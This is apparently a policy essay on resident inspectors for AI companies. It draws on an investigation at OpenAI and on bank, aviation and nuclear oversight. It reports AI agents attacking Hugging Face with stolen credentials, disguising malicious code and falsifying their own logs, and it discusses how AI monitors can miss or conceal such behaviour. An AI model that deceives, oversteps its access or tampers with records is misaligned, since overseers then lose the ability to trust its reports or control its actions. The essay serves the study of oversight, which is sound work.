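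The team could not question the model responsible for about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request it from staff. Wijk and colleagues say the staff were helpful. The team spoke in some depth with nine researchers, received more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and analysed the transcripts using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

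Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy who wants evaluators to have much stronger access, complained that they got only six days and then had to explain what they had not been allowed to do. That is a fair criticism of the original terms. But OpenAI invited the team back, and the later visits changed the findings considerably because the investigators could check whether they had been looking at the right records.

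### Choosing the records

For the first two visits, the investigators worked mainly with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the attack, such as Hugging Face's web address and the vulnerabilities the agents had used. A search for known signs tends to miss activity that nobody has recognised as part of the attack. It was still a reasonable way to begin, and nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

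On the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the 1,196 transcripts from the relevant tests that mentioned the main message board. To check how complete this collection was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board.

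Other inspectors could use this method whenever a company keeps two records of the same events. If a company left out 5% of the transcripts, and each transcript held about the same number of messages, a random sample of 100 messages would reveal the gap more than 99% of the time. If it left out only one transcript in a thousand, the sample would reveal the gap about 10% of the time. Sampling can therefore expose a carelessly chosen collection, but it is unlikely to catch someone who removes a few damning files.

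JPMorgan's examiners and the team at OpenAI both depended on others to choose much of what they saw. Embedded evaluators probably will too, especially in their first months, when they don't know what records exist. Employee-like access helps because an evaluator can run her own searches, but it helps less if the company's access controls hide the names of projects she can't open.

Other evaluators who work under contract are also likely to be limited to narrow questions. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI have a defined scope, and a company's lawyers will usually prefer such a limit. Government supervisors with a general right to information could investigate a problem beyond any agreed scope. Even they would have to choose what to examine, though. JPMorgan's examiners had broad powers but did not use them on the portfolio that mattered.

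### Projects nobody mentions

Inspectors could miss a new line of research at a frontier developer more easily than a second reactor at a nuclear plant, because the research can start with three people, a code name and some spare computing power. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. An evaluator who followed only the models approaching release would have had no reason to ask about it.

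Records of computing use would expose the largest projects, because training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks and someone has to schedule them. An inspector who can see the full schedule can ask about any large job she does not recognise. Small experiments would be much easier to miss, and a company could describe a sensitive one as routine testing. ExploitGym was a routine test in the sense that it was meant to measure what the models could do.

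Inspectors will also hear about projects from employees, as resident inspectors at nuclear plants do. This works best when staff think something is wrong. It would have helped little in May and June, because OpenAI's staff had not noticed the message boards.

### Too much to read

The investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. These covered only the agents that had used one message board in one week. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Even if each transcript had only a million tokens, they would total nearly a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all.

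The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

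About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on the model that analyzed the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. They could have reduced this risk by having a competitor's model read a sample of the same transcripts, if OpenAI had been willing to share them that way. A company might prefer to let evaluators run an outside model on the company's own servers.

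Better models will make this kind of reading faster and probably more reliable, but they will also produce more to read. Unlike an investigator who visits for six days, a resident inspector can learn what an ordinary week looks like, so she can tell which of the many oddities in the logs are new.

### What digital records make easier

The acid at Davis-Besse did its damage where nobody could look while the reactor was running, but much of the work at an AI company leaves a written record as it happens. Agents' commands, their reasoning, the code they change and the jobs they start can all be stored, copied and searched. An inspector can later go back to something they missed, and a second inspector can check the first one's reading without visiting the site again. The team at OpenAI reconstructed an attack by hundreds of agents several weeks after it ended.

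Such a trail is most useful for finding out what happened. The Senate investigators also had JPMorgan's emails and recorded phone calls, but only after the bank had lost the money. To prevent harm, someone has to look at the right part of the trail in time, or set up a monitor that does.

The records can also have gaps. When OpenAI replaced its compromised server on July 6, it erased the messages on the old one. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. Many later transcripts were missing small sections, often because the agents' working environments had been reset. Wijk and colleagues still estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board from July 7 to July 13.

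In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record themselves, making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to recognise. They looked for subtler tampering and found none, but could not rule it out. Nuclear inspectors sometimes have to worry that an operator has falsified a record, but never that the equipment has. Inspectors at an AI company would need at least one copy of the logs stored where the agents cannot reach it, and the company would have to keep staff from wiping that copy when they clean up after an incident.

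Decisions made by people will be harder to recover. If three managers agree over lunch to restart an experiment, the log will record the restart and perhaps who approved it, but not the doubts one of them raised. An evaluator who eats in the same cafeteria might hear about those doubts, if the managers are still willing to talk in front of her.

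## Would they understand what they see?

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw filters clogged with rust and did not realise that acid was eating through the reactor's lid. Logs from an AI company are harder to interpret than a dirty filter, and most of the people who can interpret them work for the company. Aviation regulators have faced the same problem for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every American aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it knows less about Boeing's planes than Boeing does, so it lets Boeing employees do much of the checking.

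### How the FAA delegates

The FAA has relied on delegation for more than 50 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It delegates because its staff is limited, aircraft keep getting more complicated, and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reasons.

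The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that let experienced manufacturers choose and manage these people themselves. Boeing pays and supervises about 1,500 of them, called authorised representatives, while they act for the FAA. Boeing's managers and advisers filter the questions that go to the FAA's engineers, which saves the agency time but means it hears less from the representatives.

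The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. But in 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it certified the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff. Of these, 24 were engineers, or one for every 62 representatives, and only six of the engineers were senior. The representatives did the detailed checks and the FAA's engineers were supposed to review the riskiest ones, so the ratio alone doesn't prove there were too few engineers. But those engineers also had certification work of their own, and only two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme. Some were new and had little experience judging whether a plane is safe.

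Delegation did coincide with an extraordinary safety record. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The House committee thinks this success made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they affected the plane's stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor made the software push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

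The FAA had known for years that MCAS existed. Boeing told the committee that its employees had repeatedly named the software to the agency and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide MCAS but objects to how Boeing described it. In June 2013, Boeing employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim, and an authorised representative agreed.

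That description affected how closely the FAA looked at MCAS. The agency relies on the manufacturer to say which changes to an older model are significant (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it.

In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS push the nose down harder at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for pilot training did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

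An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that Boeing's information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in such small pieces that its implications were hard to recognise. The panel believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known all the details, they would probably have asked for further analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the part of the tail that MCAS moved could overpower the part the pilots used to raise the nose.

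The FAA had at first reserved the right to review MCAS, but late in the process it delegated final approval back to Boeing, Insurance Journal (2020) reported. FAA engineers examined the software in detail only after the first crash. An FAA analysis then estimated that the MAX might crash 15 more times if Boeing did not fix MCAS, but the agency let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing worked on a fix. The FAA was still reviewing its engineers' draft report when the second plane crashed.

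Some of the missing knowledge was available inside Boeing. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew about the test. The rules did not require them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

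The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, and they are harsher on Boeing than a neutral reader might be. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the FAA in 2021, finding that the agency had seriously misunderstood MCAS even though it and Boeing had followed the established certification process. The auditors that Illinois will require at AI companies could have the same trouble, since they too will mainly check whether a company followed a procedure.

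### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, and more than 520 took part. Of these, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. When asked about reporting such pressure, 29% said they worried about the consequences.

People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But even if no other representatives felt pressure, about 200 of the 1,500 did, or roughly one in seven. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, said that 97% understood how to report pressure, but that is little reassurance if many were afraid to report it.

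The FAA's own staff also felt outmatched. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 54% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought the agency did not delegate appropriately. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the invited staff responded, so this survey too may overstate the discontent.

The international panel found that Boeing's procedures made it hard for representatives to raise concerns with the FAA directly. AI companies could create the same problem by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a liaison to coordinate an embedded evaluator's work, which would save everyone time. But if every technical question had to go through the liaison, the evaluator would lose one of the main benefits of working inside the company.

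### What changed at Boeing

Congress passed a law in December 2020 to strengthen the FAA's oversight of manufacturers. The FAA also said it would set up an office to stop supervisors from putting undue pressure on engineers who act on the agency's behalf. It accepted all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who still lists two as open. One of the two is to update the rule on adding new technology to older aircraft models, which is how MCAS came into use.

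The FAA also took back some of Boeing's powers. From 2019 it issued the airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX itself, and from 2022 it did the same for the 787. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA then limited production to 38 planes a month and increased its inspectors' presence in Boeing's factories.

In September 2025, the FAA returned part of the certification work to Boeing. Boeing and government inspectors alternated weeks doing the final checks and reached similar findings. On July 17, 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could resume certifying all its 737 MAX and 787 planes the following week, according to Funk (2026) in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. By then the production limit had risen to 47 a month. Government inspectors will stay in the factories, and the FAA expects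 them to spend more time looking for defects early in production.

The returned powers cover final checks on individual planes, in which an inspector decides whether Boeing built the plane properly and whether it is safe to fly. MCAS was part of the approved design, so a perfectly built 737 MAX would have had the same dangerous software. The FAA's confidence in Boeing's final checks is therefore little evidence of whether the FAA's own engineers would understand a future system like MCAS.

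The weekly turns are still a good idea for AI companies to copy. If a developer wants its own staff to review most of the alerts from its monitoring system, evaluators and staff could first judge the same 200 alerts independently to see how often the two groups disagree. This would be a better test than alternating weeks because both groups would see identical cases. It would not prove that the company's staff will be as careful once the comparison ends.

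### When the company doesn't understand either

An AI developer could easily repeat the MCAS mistake without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose it tells evaluators that it has updated the tool its agents use to run code. The update also lets agents keep running overnight and start other agents, but the engineers consider it a minor improvement. An evaluator who looks only at what the company calls new would skip the update.

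One remedy is for the developer to report every change in what its agents are allowed to do, however small it seems. After the crashes, the inspector general similarly recommended that manufacturers notify the FAA of any change to their safety assessments. One person should also see the whole system. At the FAA, flight-test staff knew what had changed, but the engineers responsible for certification did not. A team of evaluators could have the same problem if one member reads about a model's training, another reads about its permissions, and they don't regularly share what they learn.

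An evaluator at an AI company also can't rely on asking the right employee, which mostly would have worked at Boeing. A Boeing engineer could have told the FAA how MCAS worked, and a test pilot had already found out how dangerous it could be. But nobody at an AI company can fully explain why a model behaves as it does, and Cotra points out that there is no settled test for whether a model might try to undermine human control.

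For the same reason, outsiders are not as far behind. METR's single evaluator at Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's monitoring that its staff had missed. Someone who has seen several companies' systems may notice a problem that people who work on only one have stopped noticing. But this takes considerable skill, and few people who have it work outside the companies.

### Between 75 and 120 people

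If five developers each had a team of 15 inspectors, the smallest the Federal Reserve assigned to its largest banks, the program would need 75 inspectors. Teams of 20 at six developers would need 120. If inspectors served for three years on average, the program would have to replace 25 to 40 of them every year.

If all of METR's 35 or so employees, including managers and office staff, became residents, they would fill about two teams. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo Research's at OpenAI have 12 people between them. More evaluators are coming from OpenAI's other assessors and from Accenture. But a full set of bank-sized teams would need six to ten times as many people as METR and Apollo have placed.

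AI companies may not need such large teams. American nuclear plants have at least two residents each, and visiting specialists do much of the other work. A mixed arrangement would put five residents at each developer and share 20 specialists among them:

| Arrangement | Five developers | Six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Two residents each, as at nuclear plants | 10 | 12 |
| Five residents each and 20 shared specialists | 45 | 50 |
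| 15–20 residents each, as at the largest banks | 75–100 | 90–120 |

The smallest arrangement, with two people, is feasible now, but they would struggle to cover monitoring, security and alignment, let alone everything else a frontier developer does. They also couldn't work around the clock, as the agents do. Staffing one post around the clock takes five or six people, so even the largest teams could keep only three or four people on duty at night.

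The inspectors also have to be skilled. The House committee's account of the FAA's Boeing office shows that a regulator can fill its posts and still lack experienced engineers. Nguyen and colleagues expect that a new American testing body's scarcest resource will be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, because that expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. The Commerce Department's testing center would compete with METR, Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute for these people.

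### Where the people could come from

Higher pay would help. The ordinary American federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, about half of what Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise for entry-level jobs. Closing that gap for 120 people would cost about $24 million a year, a small fraction of the $400 million or more that Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend annually on embedded evaluation. American bank regulators already have their own, higher pay scales, and Congress could create one for AI supervisors too.

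An inspectorate can probably do without most of the researchers who get the largest offers, but it needs some staff whom a company's senior engineers will take seriously in an argument.

AI companies could also lend their own employees as inspectors. That would solve the shortage quickly, since Anthropic alone employs thousands of people. But an engineer who expects to return to Anthropic next year cannot independently inspect Anthropic, and sending her to OpenAI would let a competitor see OpenAI's research. The experience of Boeing's representatives suggests that people can struggle to represent the public while their employer controls their careers.

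Nguyen and colleagues propose a better use for borrowed employees. Companies would lend people to build shared testing tools, while independent institutions would carry out the evaluations. The evaluators would need to check those tools for blind spots that favor the companies, but that should take fewer people than building them.

For the longer term, the same proposal includes scholarships for students who agree to work in evaluation afterwards. American intelligence agencies use such schemes to compete with private employers. The scholarships are worth offering, but they won't staff the first teams, because a student who starts a two-year degree in autumn 2027 would not be available until 2029 and would then need experience.

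Sharing specialists could help sooner. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations that lack some of the necessary expertise form consortia or hire subcontractors. Few teams need a full-time expert on, say, how a model might hide information in its written reasoning, but several might each need one for a month. A specialist who moves between companies can also recognise a fault she has seen elsewhere. Companies would worry that she might carry secrets between them, so she would need strict limits on what she could take away.

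If governments suddenly required every developer to host 20 evaluators, consulting firms would find enough people, but many of them might know little about AI agents. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialities. This would help a developer or government tell a qualified security evaluator from someone who had taken a short course. But the accreditors would need experts too, and would initially have to recruit them from the same small group of qualified people.

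### Having AI read the logs

AI tools could let a small team examine far more material. The investigators at OpenAI had no realistic alternative to using them, since one person would have needed decades to read the transcripts. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR's account, count the use of "often-unreliable" AI agents for much of the analysis among the investigation's important limitations.

Even a fairly accurate tool would leave evaluators with a lot to check. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a week, and ten of them go seriously wrong. A tool catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand. The evaluators would receive about 1,000 false alarms along with the nine real ones. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take about 250 hours, or a week's work for more than six people. The evaluators would also have to understand the system well enough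 to tell the nine real alarms from the false ones.

The tools should improve, and evaluators could reduce the burden by having a second model check the first one's alerts. This works best if the two models make different mistakes. Two versions of the same model may both judge a deceptive message to be innocent, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the message is innocent.

Depending on the inspected company's own model creates further problems. The company controls which version the evaluators get and could withdraw it. If the model has learned to conceal a certain kind of misbehaviour, it might overlook the same behaviour in another agent's logs. Using a developer's model in this way is a form of delegation, made harder because nobody can be sure the model would answer an interviewer honestly.

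If competitors' models are off limits, evaluators could use one whose weights anyone can download, and run it on machines that the developer's staff cannot change. It would probably be less capable than the model being checked, but it would give evaluators a second opinion that the developer did not control. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to show auditors directly. Auditors could then learn something from those records, but they could not read the originals to see what a summary had left out. They should at least be able to check a random sample of the originals under tight security.

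Evaluators can measure any tool's reliability by planting cases whose answers they know. They might insert 50 altered transcripts among thousands of real ones, some with obvious misbehaviour and others with a deceptive explanation like those that misled the analysis at OpenAI. If the tool finds only 30 of them, a clean result means little. The company must not know which transcripts the evaluators altered, which is hard to arrange when its own model reads them on its own servers.

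## Would they stay independent of the company?

An inspector who finds and understands a problem may still decide not to pursue it. Bank and airline regulators have left a detailed record of how this happens, partly because a few of their employees taped meetings or reported their bosses.

### What Beim found at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks, but it did not foresee the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why. Beim could question anyone about anything, on the understanding that his report would stay secret. A commission created by Congress released it in 2011, but almost nobody noticed, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation.

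Beim interviewed dozens of employees. He found that examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that managers put findings through layers of vetting until everyone could agree on a weaker version. Several people thought supervisors deferred too much to banks. One told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove that remark from the report, and he refused.

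Some of this deference was to banks, but examiners also deferred much of the time to their own bosses. An examiner can form an independent opinion of a bank and still have that opinion cut in the third round of vetting. Beim wanted the New York Fed to hire outspoken experts, despite the risk of getting "disruptive personalities", and to rate staff on their willingness to contradict their managers.

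Critics on both the right and the left thought Beim had missed the cause of capture. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* objects that he treated capture as a management problem and put too much trust in regulators' ability to foresee crises. Demos, a left-leaning think tank, thinks the structure of the New York Fed matters more than its examiners' attitudes. The regional Feds are not government agencies, and banks choose most of their directors, so in Demos's view the banks already "own" them and have little need to capture them. If Demos is right, hiring braver examiners would not have been enough.

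### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

The New York Fed started hiring specialists to work inside the biggest banks. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, who joined in October 2011 and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed fired her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life reported on the recordings.

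In January 2012, Goldman told its examiners about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander. Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, for a fee of about $40 million. The deal would let Santander report that it had met a European capital requirement early. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called it "legal but shady" and wanted to make Goldman nervous about it. But the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him against claiming powers the Fed did not have, and the team's big meeting with Goldman ended without a confrontation. Afterwards, one examiner worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals, even though Goldman was legally required to answer the examiners' questions. Even supervisors with strong powers can therefore feel they depend on a company's goodwill.

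The second dispute was about whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra concluded that it did not. A Goldman executive had told examiners there was "no one policy per se". Silva then learned that Goldman's code of conduct had a section on conflicts, and he and his deputy spent 40 minutes trying to get Segarra to change her conclusion. He suggested writing that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but had to improve it dramatically. She refused, but offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it. Silva fired her a week later.

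Silva's wording would still have told Goldman to improve. But two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners told ProPublica that the code of conduct did not meet the Fed's guidance, which supports Segarra. The New York Fed says it fired her only for poor performance. Some colleagues found her abrasive, and she interrupts people on the recordings. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her complaint was justified.

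This story doesn't fit the usual idea of a captured regulator. Silva had been angry with Goldman since 2008, when its executives balked at helping to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers. He pressed Segarra to soften her finding because the New York Fed's lawyers disagreed with it, and he thought he had lost credibility with them over Santander. Segarra was the toughest person on the team even though she had interviewed for jobs at Goldman at least three times, contrary to what a theory based on career prospects would predict.

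### The ninth draft of a letter

If Segarra's bosses had accepted her offer, the file would have shown that they overruled her. Files at the OCC, the agency whose examiners missed the London Whale losses, often did not show when bosses had overruled an examiner. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), which reviewed the OCC's safeguards against capture, did not establish that anyone had gone easy on a bank, but an examiner who had done so would have been hard to catch.

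GAO read the records of three examinations and interviewed 69 staff. In two of the three examinations, examiners had proposed formal warnings that never reached the bank, and the files contained no explanation of how the team had decided to drop them. The OCC required its staff to delete drafts. One letter to a bank was the ninth version, and the first eight no longer existed. Bank officials sometimes bypassed the examiners and spoke to OCC executives, who did not have to record the conversation.

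Some bankers earn bonuses for avoiding formal warnings. An examiner who wanted to be kind could make an informal recommendation instead, which the bank was free to ignore. OCC policy forbade using recommendations this way, but the agency did not track them.

GAO also found that from 2015 to 2017, 86 OCC employees reported that they were leaving for a bank or a similar company. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or from bank officials who contacted them. Many people find work this way, so it is weak evidence of corruption. When an examiner joins a bank she recently examined, the OCC is supposed to have a colleague check her past work for signs of favouritism. It did 16 of these checks, and one led to a referral to investigators. In three other cases, employees had worked on matters involving their new employer within the past year and nobody checked their work.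 A reviewer would also have struggled to spot a warning that the examiner had drafted and then withdrawn, because the draft would be gone.

The OCC replied that its files already recorded examiners' conclusions, and that writing down every deliberation would leave less time for supervision. It disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations, but GAO now counts seven as implemented. Examiners must explain why a proposed warning is not in the final letter, though the OCC still does not track informal recommendations.

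### Southwest's cracked planes

The FAA's lead maintenance inspector for Southwest Airlines took the airline's side, and his own staff reported him. In March 2007, Southwest told him that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks in its Boeing 737s. The FAA had ordered these checks after a 1988 accident in which an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight and one person died.

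The inspector should have made sure that Southwest grounded the 46 affected planes. Instead, he encouraged the airline to file a voluntary disclosure, which would spare it any penalty. Southwest then said it was complying with the order, but it flew the planes on 1,451 more flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When it checked the planes, it found cracks in five of them. These figures come from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008).

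Southwest's manager for dealing with the FAA had been an FAA inspector under the same lead inspector, and had changed jobs in two weeks. The inspector general also blamed the FAA's 2003 customer service initiative, which defined customers as the people and companies that asked the agency for services. In practice those customers were airlines, and the initiative put them ahead of the flying public.

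One of the two inspectors who reported the affair had been raising concerns about Southwest's compliance since 2003. After he complained about the lead inspector, he became the subject of an anonymous complaint, apparently from Southwest. Nobody substantiated it, but the FAA took him off oversight duties for five months. The lead inspector, who admitted letting the planes fly, moved to another FAA office.

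The FAA agreed to most of the inspector general's recommendations but refused to rotate its supervising inspectors between airlines. It had trouble with Southwest again a decade later. AVweb's *FAA Admits Lax Oversight Of Southwest Airlines* reports that the Department of Transportation confirmed allegations that FAA inspectors found dealing with the airline intimidating, and that senior FAA leaders had interfered in the office that oversaw it between 2018 and 2020.

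At both Goldman and Southwest, someone on site raised a problem and a superior obstructed them. An AI evaluator's independence will therefore depend partly on her own managers, who negotiate the next contract with the company.

### Kwak on cultural capture

Most of the people in these cases had no bribe or job offer to explain their behaviour. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013), the legal scholar James Kwak argues that regulators can end up serving an industry anyway, because they sometimes make decisions for reasons other than self-interest or their considered views about policy. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's business school, summarises the three mechanisms he identifies: regulators are more likely to accept a position if it comes from people they regard as part of their own group, people whose status they look up to, or people they know and deal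 with regularly.

Suppose a nervous junior clerk and a senior trader give a bank examiner the same explanation for a broken risk limit. The trader went to the same university as the examiner, and the two have lunch together on Fridays. If she accepts the explanation only from him, all three mechanisms may be at work, and she would probably say she found him more convincing.

Cultural capture is very hard to prove, because a regulator who favours light rules may have thought carefully and decided that they are best. Kwak has written that separating cultural capture from ordinary ideology was the hard part of his work.

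Segarra's case comes close to a test of Kwak's theory. In April 2012, she presented her findings on Goldman to compliance specialists stationed at other banks. According to Segarra and another examiner who was there, the specialists agreed that Goldman's conflict-of-interest policies fell short. The examiner who raised the code of conduct in May worked on the Goldman team. The people who saw Goldman's staff every day took the kinder view, as Kwak's theory would predict. But they also knew Goldman better, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

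### Two examiners for the same bank

Stories about captured regulators are memorable partly because they are unusual, so it helps to check them against larger samples. The best-known study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), looks at state-chartered banks in the US, which state and federal supervisors take turns examining on a timetable that neither side chooses. It compares the ratings that the two gave the same bank, so any difference can't be explained by one group having worse banks to examine.

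The sample covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Examiners rate banks from 1, the best, to 5, and the main analysis used banks rated 3 or better. Seru reported in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits when federal examiners were in charge. Banks were more likely to get into serious trouble later where state examiners were more lenient, which suggests that federal examiners had some reason to be stricter.

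In the 2012 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues thought capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. In the 2013 version, they found no support for corruption as an explanation, including regulators' hope of a job at a bank. They instead attributed the gap to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money.

An examiner's leniency can cause a bank to fail even if the motive is to protect local jobs. Government supervisors of AI could be lenient for a similar reason if they came to see a developer as a national asset in the race with China. However, the study covered smaller banks that examiners visit periodically, so it can't show whether working inside a bank all year makes examiners more lenient.

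### Careers and results

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi studied a large collection of regulators' published CVs in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and that more people also joined regulatory agencies. If banks rewarded lenient examiners with jobs, examiners should instead find it harder to move to banks after a period of strict enforcement.

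Their preferred explanation is that strict and complicated rules make an examiner's knowledge more valuable. A bank that expects a hard examination wants to hire someone who knows how examiners think. This gives examiners a reason to learn the job thoroughly, and perhaps to like complicated rules. But the data cover the movement of people across many agencies, so a few examiners could still have traded favours for jobs without changing the totals.

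In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser tested whether supervision makes banks safer by comparing similar-sized banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district, so a bank near the top of its district gets more attention than one of the same size in a district with many larger banks. They found that the banks with more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

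*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a sudden loss of supervision. In 1983, the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff did not go with it. The associations it oversaw then took much more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed. Texas also had an oil and property bust in the 1980s, so the comparison depends on separating the effects of the bust from those of the lost supervision.

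These two studies are the best reason not to treat capture as a decisive objection to resident inspectors. The banks that got the most attention were safer, and losing supervisors mattered, which would not have been the case if regular contact made supervisors useless. But the supervisors in both studies were officials with legal powers. An evaluator who can only write a report might have a smaller effect, even if she were just as independent.

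### Pay, shares and friends

Money could distort an AI evaluator's judgement more than a bank examiner's, because the gap in pay can be so large. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year and could earn $400,000 at the company she inspects. If a harsh finding cut her chance of getting that job by ten percentage points, she would lose an expected $80,000 in pay over four years.

The study of regulators' careers suggests that the prospect of a job at the company would affect some of an evaluator's findings more than others. An evaluator who finds a clever way around the company's monitoring has shown a skill the company wants to hire. She would have more to lose by reporting that an executive had ignored the safety team, or that a profitable model should stay unreleased. So material capture, where self-interest makes an evaluator lenient, may do little harm to the technical work and much more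 to findings about people and decisions. A record of strong technical findings, such as METR's on Anthropic's monitoring, is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator would also report something that embarrassed the leadership.

Shares are easier to deal with. Anthropic already requires that its evaluators hold none of its equity. Indirect interests are harder, such as when an evaluator's husband works at the company, or when she still owns shares in a competitor and would gain from a bad report. Bank regulators have detailed rules for some of this. An OCC examiner whose spouse works for a bank may not work on any part of that bank's holding company, and one who used to work at a bank may not work on it for two years. A similar two-year rule for AI evaluators would exclude some of the best-qualified people, but only from evaluating their former employers.

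Friendships are harder to write rules about. The OCC rules that GAO describes cover relatives, loans, pensions and former jobs, but Gyges criticised ties between METR and AI companies that include friendships and shared social circles. A rule that barred evaluators from knowing anyone at the company would leave almost nobody to do the work. It would also lose the rapport that Leicht considers one of the evaluators' main advantages.

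Kwak's point about status probably applies more strongly to AI than to banking. Many bank examiners don't want to be traders, whereas many AI evaluators are researchers themselves and may have become interested in AI by reading papers by the company's senior staff. When a test result is ambiguous, as it often is in this field, an evaluator may accept a famous researcher's interpretation over her own. Official recognition could narrow this gap in status. Leicht expects it to help evaluators recruit, because it would show elite researchers that they can have as much influence outside a company as on its safety team.

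### Agreeing about the danger

Evaluators and AI companies' safety staff often share a belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Bank examiners and bankers have nothing quite like this in common. The shared belief could make evaluators tougher. Someone who thinks a badly trained model might kill her family has a stronger reason to report it than most examiners have to report a missing policy, and a higher salary may not tempt her much. She may also find allies on the safety team who want an outsider to raise concerns that their own managers won't listen to.

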